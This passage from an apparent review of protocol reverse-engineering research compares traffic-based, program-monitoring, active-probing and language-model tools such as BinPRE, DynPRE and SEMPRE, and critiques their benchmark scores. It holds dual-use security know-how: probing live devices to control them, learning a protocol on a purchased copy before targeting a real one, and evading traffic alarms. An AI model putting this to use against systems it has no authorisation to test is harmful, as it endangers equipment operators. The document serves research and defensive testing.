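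Traffic-based tools need recordings with enough messages of each type to form a group, and the values should vary within each type. If the values don't vary, a length field looks like a constant. Adding more types without more examples of each can make the results worse. Cui and colleagues call the dependence on the recording fundamental, because a tool that uses only traffic cannot infer a format that never occurs in it.

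### Watching the program that receives the messages

The receiving program contains the rules for reading a message, including rules that no recorded message used. Taint tracking is one way to recover them. A monitor labels each byte of an incoming message, and anything the program copies or calculates from that byte carries the same label. The monitor records every instruction that handles labelled data, which shows how the program used each byte.

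Suppose a controller's software receives the Modbus read request. It loads bytes 5 and 6 as one number and uses it to decide how much more to read, so those bytes are a length. It compares byte 8 with a series of constants and jumps to a different routine for each match, so byte 8 is a command. In a protocol with a checksum, the program computes a value from many bytes in a loop and compares it with the checksum field.

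A single request can reveal the length field here, whereas comparing read requests would not, because they all have the same length. Program-based tools therefore need few messages. In Jiang and colleagues' test of their own tool, BinPRE, the average F1 for field boundaries was 0.86 with 50 messages per protocol and 0.87 with five.

The monitor records only what the program does with the messages it receives, so it records nothing about how the program handles a write command unless someone sends one. It also records nothing useful about bytes that the program ignores, and BinPRE scored 0 at identifying padding bytes.

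The analyst needs a copy of the program that can be run under the monitor. Ye and colleagues note that this is often impossible, because manufacturers protect the firmware of household devices and the server's program is usually harder to get than the client's. Developers can also disguise their code to obstruct such analysis. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. BinPRE's monitoring makes the program take 59% longer, and the analysis of 50 messages takes less than two minutes on a laptop processor, whereas Discoverer needed 6 to 12 hours for several million messages.

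### From Polyglot to BinPRE

Caballero, Yin and colleagues (2007) introduced *Polyglot*, one of the first tools to infer a message's format by observing how the receiving program processes it. They argued that traffic alone contains too little information about meaning. Polyglot treats neighbouring bytes as one field if a single instruction reads them, then uses lengths, separators and keywords to find larger fields. AutoFormat (2008) also records which routines are running when the program reads each byte, and uses this to find fields nested inside other fields. Tupni (2008) looks for loops, since programs usually process a list of similar records by repeating the same instructions.

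These rules fail when a programmer writes code in a way the tool's designers did not expect. In a DNP3 program that Jiang and colleagues examined, the checksum routine reads an 11-byte block of data one byte at a time, so the rule about single instructions splits the block into 11 fields. The routine also loops through the first eight bytes of the header, which causes Tupni to merge five separate fields into one.

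BinPRE compares the whole sequence of operations that the program performs on each byte and joins neighbouring bytes whose sequences are similar. It joins all 11 data bytes because they go through the same five operations, and it separates the two checksum bytes after them because the program handles those differently. It measures similarity with Needleman–Wunsch, the algorithm that Protocol Informatics applied to the messages themselves. The algorithm works better on operation sequences because the program usually treats the bytes of one field alike even when their values differ.

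Caballero, Poosankam and colleagues (2009) built Dispatcher to analyse botnets, where an analyst may need to rewrite messages in both directions to contain an infected machine without alerting its controller. The analyst can usually get the program on the infected machine but not the one that sends the orders. Dispatcher therefore works out the format of the messages a program sends as well as those it receives, and it infers what fields mean from the known behaviour of standard library functions. For example, if bytes in an outgoing message come from a function that returns the computer's network address, the field almost certainly holds that address. Sija and colleagues reproduce Dispatcher's result for a 58-byte MegaD botnet message that includes the infected machine's identification number, processor and network address.

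### Five tools on the same messages

Jiang and colleagues tested BinPRE and several older tools on eight protocols, using 50 messages for each. They rebuilt Polyglot, AutoFormat and Tupni from the published descriptions because the originals were not available. When they checked the rebuilt tools against examples in the original papers, the output matched except for slight differences in Tupni's. The table gives F1 scores for field boundaries, except in the last row, which gives the share of true fields whose start and end were both identified correctly.

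| Protocol | BinPRE | Polyglot | AutoFormat | Tupni | BinaryInferno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| S7comm | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Ethernet/IP | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| DNP3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| DNS | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FTP | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| TFTP | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
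| HTTP | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Whole fields right | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

Watching the program clearly helps, and it helps more with whole fields than with boundaries. (DynPRE, which sends queries to a running server, averaged 0.54 for boundaries and 0.24 for whole fields.) But some scores are less impressive than they look. Cutting the Modbus read request after every byte scores 0.76 under the same counting rule, so BinaryInferno's 0.79 on Modbus may mean very little. BinPRE is the only tool made by the team that ran the test, and a 2026 re-run by another team gave lower scores.

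The results also vary greatly with the protocol. Polyglot scores higher than BinPRE on S7comm, a protocol for Siemens controllers, where BinPRE mistakenly joins some neighbouring fields because the receiving program handles them so similarly. On TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, Polyglot scores 0.36 and BinPRE 0.96. An average over eight protocols is therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform on another one.

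Even a rough format can be useful, though. Jiang and colleagues gave the results to a fuzzer, ran it for ten hours and counted the branches (alternative paths through the code) that it reached in a Modbus server. Random messages reached 32 branches, Polyglot's formats 91 and BinPRE's results 109, so Polyglot gave about three-quarters of BinPRE's improvement despite its mistakes. Finding the new vulnerability required more accuracy, because it involved a length field and the data that the length describes, and only BinPRE identified both correctly.

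### Meaning is harder than boundaries

The older tools in this test could label very few kinds of field. Polyglot's F1 for finding the command field was 0.14, and both Polyglot and Tupni scored 0.56 for length fields. AutoFormat didn't label fields at all. BinPRE averaged 0.81 across its six labels, partly by comparing messages after monitoring the program.

That comparison raised BinPRE's score for command fields from 0.35 to 0.80. The 0.80 is the average of perfect scores on four protocols and 0 on DNP3, where messages with different commands have very similar formats. Jiang and colleagues left out DNS, FTP and HTTP because BinPRE had not isolated the command field correctly in those protocols. Counting those three as zeros would lower the average to 0.50.

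A correct label also gives only a small part of a field's meaning. An analyst who knows that byte 8 of a Modbus request is a command still does not know that 3 reads registers and 6 writes to one. According to Cui and colleagues, tools that use only traffic can recognise only the kinds of meaning that their designers defined in advance. Dispatcher can infer more of the meaning when a field comes from a library function with a known purpose, but a pump controller's registers do not come from such a function.

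### Why the test protocols flatter the tools

These experiments keep using the same protocols. In the 2018 survey by Sija and colleagues, 21 of 39 approaches used HTTP and, according to the survey's tables, 14 used DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. FTP, SMTP and SMB are also common. Nearly all of these protocols have public documentation. Researchers need correct answers to score results against, and they usually get them from programs such as Ethereal and its successor Wireshark, which can decode a message only if someone has already described its format. Jiang and colleagues mention that S7comm was once proprietary, but by the time of their test Wireshark could decode it and a free program was available to run.

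Testing on popular protocols helps the tools. Designers know these protocols, so they can hardly avoid building rules that suit them. Cui and colleagues, for example, used the same HTTP recording to adjust Discoverer and to evaluate it, although they say they hardly tailored the tool to HTTP. Researchers can also download varied, unencrypted recordings and working servers for these protocols, whereas an outsider with one unfamiliar device may have only a few repetitive messages and no program.

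Text protocols make the task even easier because they contain repeated keywords and visible separators such as spaces. According to *Refining Network Message Segmentation with Principal Component Analysis* (2023), most existing approaches work only on text protocols, while embedded devices often send binary data to save space. The high scores on HTTP in older papers are therefore weak evidence that those methods would work on industrial equipment.

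Some tests have used undocumented protocols. Besides Dispatcher's work on MegaD, Ye and colleagues used NetPlier on the protocol of Google Nest, a smart-home system, and learned enough to control an air conditioner through it. They also worked out the commands of a recent piece of malware and used them to trigger its hidden behaviour. These cases show that the tools can help with undocumented protocols, but they are successes that the tools' developers chose to report, so they do not show how often attempts fail.

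### How automatic the tools are

Sija and colleagues found that almost all of the 39 approaches involve manual work at some stage, although almost all are claimed to be fully automatic. The manual step may be large. Wondrack says in *Automatic Network Protocol Analysis*, a set of slides on another program-based tool, that people still had to sort the messages into types, which is the problem that Discoverer and NetPlier try to solve. Chandler and colleagues openly designed BinaryInferno as an assistant. It describes what it recognises and leaves the rest to an analyst, who can divide the messages into better groups and run it again.

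The survey also concludes that watching a program gives more accurate results than reading traffic. Yet 29 of the 39 approaches use only traffic, 8 use only the program, and 2 use both. This is probably because anyone on the right network can record messages, but few people can run the other side's software. Sija and colleagues add that laboratory traffic never fully matches what happens on real networks, and that few of the traffic-based methods are usable in real operations.

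## Experiments that question a running implementation

A tool that can send messages can test a server directly instead of waiting for the right traffic to appear. For example, it can change the length bytes of a Modbus request and see how the server reacts, or send messages in an order that no ordinary client would use. Researchers have tried both, mostly on servers they ran themselves.

### Changing one byte at a time

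*DynPRE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that starts from a recorded session and replays the client's side of it to a live server. A plain replay often fails because many protocols give each session a new number that the client must repeat. The team found such numbers in 16 of the 50 protocols they examined. DynPRE finds the bytes of a reply that differ from the recording, searches the recording's later requests for the old value or a simple function of it, and tests each possible rule by replaying the session. A Xiaomi camera, for example, sends a counter in its first reply and rejects the next request unless it contains that counter plus one. DynPRE worked out this rule and updated the counter in the messages it sent.

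Once the replay works, DynPRE changes one byte of a request at a time and compares the replies. It joins neighbouring bytes into one field if changing either has the same effect on the reply. It sends each changed request more than once so it can ignore parts of the reply that vary anyway, such as the time. For each test it opens a new connection and repeats the earlier requests, which usually returns the server to the same state.

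The Modbus read request shows how this can work and how it can fail. Suppose a controller has 1,000 registers and the tool inverts every bit of the byte it is testing. Inverting either byte of the quantity raises it above the 125 registers that Modbus allows in one read. The controller sends the same error both times, so the tool correctly joins the two bytes. Inverting the first byte of the address changes it to a register that does not exist, which also causes an error. But inverting the second byte changes it to register 149, which does exist, so the controller returns data and the tool would split the address in two.

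### What the replies add

On 12 public protocols, DynPRE's F1 for field boundaries averaged 0.70, and it got 50% of the true fields exactly right. NEMESYS, the best of the traffic-only tools in the test, managed 0.55 and 31%. DynPRE hardly needed a large recording: it got 48% of fields right with ten messages and 51% with a thousand. (It did worse in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, who used a different set of protocols and were testing a tool of their own.)

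Extra data explains little of DynPRE's advantage. Luo and colleagues also gave the older tools the server replies that DynPRE had collected. Netzob's share of exactly right fields rose from 15% to 23%, but BinaryInferno's hardly changed. The older tools had no record of which change to a request had produced which reply, and most of the information seems to lie in that link. But the team left out the changed requests because many were invalid, so the older tools still had less data than DynPRE.

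The method depends on a server that replies often. In AMQP, a protocol for passing messages between programs, the server rarely replies when a client publishes something. DynPRE scored 0.06 out of 1 for sorting messages by type on the largest AMQP recording, but 1 on each of the two smaller ones.

The team also tried five home devices: a light, a lighting hub, a smart plug, a camera and a router. They recorded seven actions, such as switching on the light, and generated new messages from the formats DynPRE inferred. The new messages triggered 15 actions, including dimming the light and switching it off. This is better evidence about undocumented protocols than another score on HTTP. However, the task was easier than it sounds because the light's brightness command contains the readable text "set_bright" followed by the number, and the researchers used the devices' private keys to decrypt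 traffic where necessary.

With the thousand-message recordings, an average run lasted 259 minutes and involved 50,344 connections and almost 4 million messages.

### Learning the order of messages

DynPRE infers message order only from the recorded sessions. To find out what happens in other orders, researchers have used L* and its successors.

Cho, Babić and colleagues (2010), in *Inference and Analysis of Formal Models of Botnet Command and Control Protocols*, used this approach to model the protocol of MegaD, the spam botnet whose message formats Dispatcher had recovered. They sent queries to the botnet's control servers over the internet, and each response was slow to arrive. By storing earlier responses and predicting others, they cut the number of queries and the time about tenfold, from days to hours. The model exposed weak points in the protocol and let them infer that the botnet's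 servers communicated through a channel the researchers could not observe. Because they had no specification of MegaD to check the model against, they tested the method on Postfix, a mail server, and compared the result with the public mail standard.

MegaD is the clearest example here of researchers learning an undocumented state machine by querying a running implementation, though they already knew the message formats.

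*Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (de Ruiter and Poll, 2015) used similar learning for a different purpose, to find implementations that depart from TLS's public specification. De Ruiter and Poll gave a learning program up to eight message types and had it query nine implementations, some in several versions. The table shows a selection. The test sequences replace equivalence questions, and the OpenSSL runs left out one message type.

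| Server | States | Membership questions | Test sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 min |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 min |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1g | 16 | 1,016 | 4,171 | 31 min |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2 | 7 | 350 | 902 | 6 min |
| miTLS 0.1.3 | 6 | 392 | 517 | 53 min |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 6 | 392 | 517 | 18 min |
| RSA BSAFE for C | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8 h 16 min |

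Checking a model takes more work than building it. The tests guarantee a correct model only if the server has at most two more states than the learner found. De Ruiter and Poll avoided much of this work by not extending a sequence after the server closed the connection. In one comparison, this cut the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from about four hours to 27 minutes. BSAFE for C leaves the connection open at the end of the exchange, so the shortcut did not help, and the run took more than eight hours.

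The models revealed new flaws in three implementations. In GnuTLS 3.3.8, the learner reached extra states by sending a heartbeat, a message that keeps a connection alive, during the opening exchange. The heartbeat erased the server's record of earlier messages, which the two sides use to check for tampering. Java's TLS library let a client skip the message that switches on encryption, after which the server accepted unencrypted data. In OpenSSL, sending that message a second time made both directions use the same keys. The developers fixed all three flaws.

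A person still had to decide whether an odd path in a model was dangerous. De Ruiter and Poll also point out that the method would miss a back door that opens after a client sends the same message 100 times. It would also fail to find mistakes in how a program reads a message's contents, such as the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL.

A learner can discover only behavior that the messages on its list can trigger. In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used 94 message types for SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, while earlier studies used at most 21. Their list included messages that a client should never send during the opening exchange. They learned 33 state machines from ten servers and found that seven of the servers broke a rule against optional messages at that stage. One of the forbidden messages led them to a flaw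 in the SSH server of Erlang, a programming platform. The flaw let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. A flaw in another product, Tectia, let an attacker who was on the network and had an account on the server log a victim into the attacker's account.

Even this study covered only the opening exchange. Bäumer and colleagues consider it infeasible to learn the complete SSH state machine.

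### Where a language model could help

In these studies, people chose the message types, wrote the software that produced them and interpreted the results. Language models have begun to do parts of this work. In *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025), a model selects the relevant protocol states and writes a program that generates test sequences. The method found 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in three widely used implementations. The agents in *Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (2025) build state machines for testing from a written specification, which an undocumented protocol does not have.

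*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) comes closer to Angluin's procedure. A language model proposes a regular expression, which is a compact description of a regular language. A teacher program returns strings that the expression gets wrong, and the model revises it. The teacher groups similar mistakes into one pattern so the model can correct many at once. But the teacher finds the mistakes by comparing the proposal with the correct answer, and devices don't provide such a comparison.

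A language model might help more by predicting which messages are worth sending. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* reports that learning becomes at least ten times faster when the learner knows something about which messages cause errors. A language model that recognises a familiar design could supply such knowledge, though its guesses would sometimes be wrong. A language model might also help interpret the results. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) automatically checks learned models against security rules and leaves the use of a language model to write those rules for future work.

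None of these systems uses a language model to choose messages to send to a device whose protocol is unknown. SEMPRE, the tool by Xu and colleagues, uses one to interpret what a program did with protocol messages.

### What the experiments took for granted

Like any L* learner, de Ruiter and Poll's had to reset the server between queries, which is easy with TLS because a new connection normally starts from the initial state. A controller may keep state across connections, and restarting it may stop whatever it controls. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), a survey of learning-based testing, mentions a method for systems that a tester cannot reset, so a reset is not always required.

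A more serious limitation is that the method needs a translator, software that turns message types into valid bytes. TLS messages depend on keys and on all earlier messages, so a TLS translator has to implement most of TLS. Bäumer and colleagues wrote their own SSH implementation to serve as the translator. Both teams therefore knew their protocol in detail before the learning began. They showed that a program can map an implementation's behavior with a few thousand queries, but not that it can do so for an unfamiliar protocol.

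An agent facing such a protocol would have to build the translator from inferred formats. If it got a field wrong, the device might reject every message of that type, and the learner would accurately model how the device handles malformed messages rather than valid ones. Checksums cause the same problem for DynPRE, because changing any byte makes the checksum wrong. For one protocol, Luo and colleagues first ran a separate tool to work out the checksum formula. In their main tests, they switched off encryption and authentication.

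The replies also have to be consistent. MiTLS sometimes answered so late that its reply seemed to answer the next message, so de Ruiter and Poll had to lengthen the waiting time. As a result, miTLS took 53 minutes to learn, while BSAFE for Java took 18 for the same number of questions. OpenSSL stored heartbeats and answered them after the opening exchange. Each additional heartbeat created a new state, so the researchers had to remove heartbeats from the list of messages they sent.

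### Questioning servers on the internet

*Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola et al., 2025) reports the first large-scale attempt to learn TLS state machines from live servers. The researchers chose 7,337 domains from bug bounty programmes, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. Learning finished for 1,285 (22%) of the 5,851 domains that supported TLS.

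Only 173 domains blocked the researchers. Nearly all the other failed runs exceeded a time limit of 24 hours for the first list of messages or 72 hours for the second. The failed runs had many more contradictory answers than the successful ones, possibly because servers with different software share an address, so the same question can reach a different machine each time. When answers conflicted, the team asked the question seven more times and took the most common reply, but this was often not enough.

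Among the domains where learning did finish, eleven had a flaw that let an attacker on the network tamper with the opening exchange undetected, and two leaked information about encrypted data.

In the live study, the researchers paused for at least 1.5 seconds after each connection to avoid overloading servers. The number of connections therefore matters much more than in a laboratory. In a local test on OpenSSL, the smallest message list needed 140,707 connections with a simple cache of earlier answers, and 2,447 when the learner also skipped unnecessary queries. At 1.5 seconds each, the pauses alone would take 2.4 days in the first case and about an hour in the second. The pauses in an average DynPRE run would take 21 hours, while the whole run took just over four hours in the laboratory.

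These targets were also unusually favourable, because TLS is thoroughly documented, the team had an excellent translator, and the owners had invited security testing. A 22% success rate under those conditions suggests that laboratory success rates will not hold for unfamiliar live systems, although an agent seeking less than a complete state machine might need far fewer queries.

### What probing can do to equipment

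De Ruiter and Poll's learner sent 909 sequences to BSAFE for Java in 18 minutes. If each sequence included a failed login, and the device locked the account for 15 minutes after every five failures, the same experiment would take about 45 hours. A permanent lock would end it after the fifth failure. Rate limits have a similar effect, and Luo and colleagues note that servers may refuse requests after frequent connections.

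Probing is also easy to notice. DynPRE's Modbus run exchanged 4.5 million messages in 127 minutes, or nearly 600 a second. An operator's computer that reads a controller once a second would take 26 days to exchange that many. Even a simple alarm on traffic volume would detect that rate. Slower probing attracts less attention, but a single strange message can still set off an alarm. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* accounts for this risk in its benchmark by voiding a run if the agent commits a "loud" violation of the protocol.

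Some messages change the device permanently. In the home-device tests, messages generated from DynPRE's formats deleted a group of lights from the hub and cleared the router's list of blocked websites. Luo and colleagues suggest restarting a device or resetting it through its app between probes, which is reasonable for a desk lamp but not for a pump in use. In the Modbus read request, changing the function byte from 3 to 6 turns "read three registers starting at 108" into "write the value 3 to register 108". The new message is valid and the same length, so the controller has no technical reason to reject it.

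A message that contains no command can still do harm by making the receiving software fail. *Stateful Protocol Fuzzing* describes a tool that learns state machines to test control-system software. It crashed an implementation of EPICS, which runs equipment such as particle accelerators, and the maintainer fixed the bug. Because the tool was looking for crashes, its result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary scan would cause one. DynPRE's tests on industrial protocols don't show this either, because they used server programs with no machinery attached.

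These risks matter less to an attacker who can buy the same device. The attacker could crash and restart a copy thousands of times, learn the protocol there, and send only a few well-formed messages to the real target. Limits on probing therefore protect a common router much less than a one-of-a-kind controller. Even with a common router, the copy may run a different software version from the target.

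## Experiments with language models

Researchers have given language models published specifications, source code, compiled programs or recorded traffic. Only the last two are what an outsider would have when studying an undocumented device. Papers on experiments with the first two also use words such as "inference" in their titles, so a model that only read a specification or source code can seem to have recovered an unknown protocol.

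### Starting from a specification or source code

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Based LLM Evaluation For Protocol State Machine Inference*, Maklad, Wael and colleagues (2025) gave two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the public standard for RTSP, a protocol that controls streaming video. Software split the standard into chunks and retrieved those most relevant to each question. The models then had to add requests at suitable places in a client's sequence of messages, to give a fuzzer better starting material.

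Access to the standard reduced the word error rate from 49% to 25% for Gemma and from 50% to 28% for Llama. This rate measures how many words would have to change to match a reference answer. But the experiment compared text and did not score a state machine, so a sequence with one request in a forbidden position could still have a low error rate.

Without the standard to consult, Llama's error rate was 17% for DESCRIBE, a request that most RTSP clients send, and 86% for ANNOUNCE, which is much rarer. Llama had probably seen many more examples of DESCRIBE in its training text. With the standard, its error rate for ANNOUNCE was still 40%.

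FlowFSM is another system that extracts state machines from published standards. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* lists a 2024 study in which Ma and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo read the specification of Matter, a protocol for home devices, and used the results to fuzz 23 real devices.

ProtocolGPT, a 2024 tool, infers a protocol's state machine from source code. A large program doesn't fit into a model's input, and accuracy falls as the amount of code grows, so ProtocolGPT first removes code unrelated to the state machine. It then prompts a model to identify the states, message types and transitions. Its precision on six implementations was above 90%, but precision doesn't measure how much it missed. States and messages also often have plain English names in source code, which compilation usually removes.

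These systems can help people test software whose rules are already available. Someone with a locked controller has neither the specification nor the source.

### How SEMPRE works

SEMPRE, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, needs one message and the compiled program that receives it. It uses o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. A monitor taken from BinPRE runs the program on the message and records which instructions handle each byte. SEMPRE also records the program's loops, as Tupni does. The model receives these records and the message.

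The model starts at the first byte and proposes up to five places where the first field might end. For the Modbus read request, it might suggest ending the field after byte 1, 2 or 4. It repeats this from each of those places, producing a tree of possible divisions. The tree could become enormous, because there are 2,048 ways to divide a 12-byte message into fields and about 2.4 × 10^24 ways to divide an 82-byte one. To limit the search, the model gives each partial division a penalty from 0 to 1, depending on how badly it conflicts with the program's behaviour and with common protocol patterns. SEMPRE drops the branches with high penalties early and keeps the complete division with the lowest penalty.

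Next, the model labels the fields five at a time. It can give each field a type, such as integer or string, and a function, such as length or command. It also marks labels as certain. SEMPRE keeps those labels fixed and searches for the boundaries again. For example, if bytes 5 and 6 of the Modbus request are certainly a length with the value 6, any division of the remaining bytes has to fit that length. Labeling and boundary search alternate until the model finds nothing more to improve. If this takes too many rounds, SEMPRE starts again.

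Some messages contain a complete message of another protocol. In one 82-byte Ethernet/IP message, the last 36 bytes belong to CIP, a separate industrial protocol. BinPRE put all 36 inside a single 52-byte field. SEMPRE asks the model whether any part of a message looks like a separate message, and if so, runs the whole field search on that part.

Xu and colleagues write in the abstract that this process improves steadily until it converges, and in the introduction they claim to prove that it reaches a local optimum, a solution that no small change would improve. They withdraw that claim in the body of the paper. A message can be divided and labelled in only finitely many ways, so a process that improves at every step must eventually stop. But Xu and colleagues have to assume that every accepted step is an improvement and that the labels marked as certain are reliable, and they acknowledge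 that the model can violate both assumptions. A confident mistake in the first round could therefore stay fixed and distort everything after it.

### SEMPRE's results

Xu and colleagues tested SEMPRE on 360 messages from the eight protocols that Jiang and colleagues had used for BinPRE. SEMPRE's F1 for field detection was 0.76, compared with 0.39 for BinPRE. It scored 0.72 for field types, compared with 0.14, and 0.74 for field functions, compared with 0.35.

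These averages pool all the fields, so protocols with many fields count for more. Ethernet/IP and HTTP supply 62% of the fields. If each protocol counts equally, the field scores become 0.80 for SEMPRE and 0.47 for BinPRE, a smaller but still large gap.

The gap in type scores depends partly on how answers were marked. BinPRE often assigns several types to one field, and Xu and colleagues counted the answer as wrong even if one of the types was right. As a result, BinPRE scored zero for types on DNP3, although its field score there was 0.70. The rule has a reasonable justification, since a tool could otherwise gain points by guessing, but it understates BinPRE's usefulness to an analyst who doesn't mind choosing between suggestions.

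SEMPRE labeled functions with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.61. An analyst could trust most of its function labels but would have to work out the roughly four in ten functions it missed.

The model's input limit constrained SEMPRE on DNP3. The receiving program checks nearly every byte, so the monitor produces a very long record, and SEMPRE could pass less than a tenth of it to the model. SEMPRE's field score was 0.80, compared with 0.91 for AutoFormat, which can use the whole record.

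Xu and colleagues also tested which parts of SEMPRE matter, using ten messages from each protocol. Without the search for inner messages or the repeated rounds, the field score was 0.58. Adding the search for inner messages raised it to 0.76, mostly because of Ethernet/IP and HTTP. Adding the repeated rounds left the field score at 0.76 but raised the type score from 0.56 to 0.62 and the function score from 0.58 to 0.74.

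This is awkward for the paper's main idea, which is that labels and boundaries improve each other. In this test, going back and forth improved the labels, but its gains and losses on boundaries cancelled out. The HTTP score rose from 0.62 to 0.74, while FTP fell from 0.47 to 0.32 and Modbus from 1.00 to 0.91. (Another test, on extra nested protocols, is no help, because its table repeats scores from a different test under other protocol names.)

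A small test on the Mirai botnet shows more clearly what a language model can add. BinPRE assumes that a program reads each message once, but Mirai reads the same block of memory twice, and BinPRE's accuracy on ten Mirai messages was close to zero. When Xu and colleagues gave it information about the second reading, its field score rose to 0.55. SEMPRE scored 0.83 with or without that information and got every boundary right in nine of the ten messages. The language model could interpret behaviour that BinPRE's designers had not planned for. But Mirai's source code has been public since 2016, so o3 may well have been trained on it.

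### The dispute over the older tools

Xu and colleagues ran six older tools on their messages, and all six did much worse than in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

| Tool | Average field score, Jiang and colleagues | Average field score, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BinPRE | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AutoFormat | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| DynPRE | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Polyglot | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Tupni | 0.68 | 0.33 |
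| BinaryInferno | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Xu and colleagues rightly object that the BinPRE paper scores field boundaries, including the start and end of the message, instead of whole fields. In their example, three of a tool's five boundaries are correct, for a precision of 0.6, but only one of its four fields is right.

But it does not explain most of the difference between the two sets of scores. Jiang and colleagues also reported that BinPRE got 73% of whole fields right, while in the new test its recall was only 0.52, even with each protocol counted equally.

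The new scores also probably count boundaries rather than whole fields. The paper first defines precision and recall by boundaries, then says its metrics work at the level of fields. In one of the paper's examples, Polyglot splits a TFTP file name into single bytes, but its recall on TFTP is 1.00. That score would be very hard to reach if Polyglot had to find each file name whole. A tool that splits a message at every byte finds every boundary, and Polyglot's precision of 0.14 fits that explanation.

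Differences in the messages or in how the tools were set up probably matter more. Jiang and colleagues had released only their Modbus messages, so Xu and colleagues had to find or record others. BinPRE scored 1.00 on Modbus in both tests, but its score on S7comm fell from 0.83 to 0.05. The precision and recall behind the lower score imply that it proposed fewer than 30 fields in 41 messages that contained 798. It seems more likely that BinPRE failed to process the messages than that it analysed them badly.

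BinaryInferno and DynPRE raise a different problem, because Xu and colleagues had to write their own versions from the published descriptions. Their version of BinaryInferno scored 0.19 on Modbus, whereas BinaryInferno scored 0.79 in the earlier test. Their version of DynPRE has results for only four of the eight protocols, and on two of those it could process only some of the messages.

Each team's tool did best in that team's own test. SEMPRE may well be better than BinPRE, but comparing a score of 0.76 in one paper with 0.86 in the other does not establish that. A third team would have to run both tools on the same messages.

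### How much did the model already know?

All eight protocols have public descriptions, and o3's training data probably included many of them. To test how much this helped, Xu and colleagues reran both SEMPRE and o3 alone with a prompt that forbade the use of any background knowledge of the eight protocols. The table shows the field scores.

| Protocol | SEMPRE | SEMPRE, knowledge forbidden | o3 alone | o3 alone, knowledge forbidden |
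|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| S7comm | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Ethernet/IP | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| DNP3 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| DNS | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| FTP | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| TFTP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| HTTP | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

SEMPRE's average fell only from 0.76 to 0.72, which suggests that it finds most boundaries without relying on memory. However, its scores on Ethernet/IP and DNP3 fell sharply, while its HTTP score rose from 0.60 to 0.85. Without that rise, the average would have dropped to roughly 0.67.

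The labels suffered much more. The type score fell from 0.72 to 0.45 and the function score from 0.74 to 0.43. This makes sense, because the record of the program's behaviour shows which bytes belong together but often leaves their purpose open. A model that recognises the protocol can fill in the rest from memory. The largest drop in the function scores for a single protocol was on DNP3, from 0.90 to 0.31, and that is where the model had received less than a tenth of the program record. (The published scores for Ethernet/IP are inconsistent. Its function score is 0.67 in one table and 1.00 in another, and the second figure matches its precision.)

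But a prompt can only tell a model not to use what it has learned; it cannot remove that knowledge. As evidence that the instruction worked, Xu and colleagues cite the fact that o3 did worse on average when it received the same instruction without SEMPRE. The fall on S7comm, from 0.80 to 0.18, shows that the instruction changed what the model did. But o3's score on DNS rose from 0.70 to 0.87, higher than the full SEMPRE system's score, and its scores on DNP3 and HTTP rose too. These scores should not have risen if the instruction only took away useful knowledge.

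Some of these changes may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues report one score per setting, without the spread over repeated runs. They also describe an earlier trial in which o3 alone scored below 0.50 on S7comm and DNS, compared with 0.80 and 0.70 in the table. A model told to forget a protocol may also act as if it doesn't know it and make mistakes it otherwise wouldn't, in which case the test would exaggerate how much the labels depend on memory.

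Xu and colleagues also tested three little-known protocols, KTP, CCN and Xfer, whose code they found on GitHub. SEMPRE scored 0.71 for fields, 0.43 for types and 0.77 for functions. BinPRE scored 0.41, 0.19 and 0.11, and o3 alone scored 0.52, 0.31 and 0.43. SEMPRE's type score is close to what it got when the prompt forbade prior knowledge, but its function score is far higher.

That difference supports only weak conclusions, because the whole test has just 26 messages and 57 fields with a function label, and the results vary a lot. SEMPRE got a perfect field score on CCN but 0.50 on KTP, where o3 alone got 0.57. The code for all three protocols is public, so it might have been in a model's training data, though a model is unlikely to have learned it as well as HTTP. The protocols' designs may also follow common conventions, so the test provides some evidence about obscure protocols but little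 about unusual ones. An invented protocol that departs from familiar designs, as in the benchmark that *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* describes, would better distinguish inference from memory.

SEMPRE's performance depends heavily on the choice of model. Its field score was 0.76 with o3, 0.58 with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and 0.49 with Hy3. Xu and colleagues call the results comparable and point out that SEMPRE still beat BinPRE with either replacement. But o3 without SEMPRE scored 0.53, higher than the full system with Hy3. Since replacing the model can lower the score as much as removing the whole procedure, a model stronger than o3 might also raise it considerably.

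### Values that the model could not have remembered

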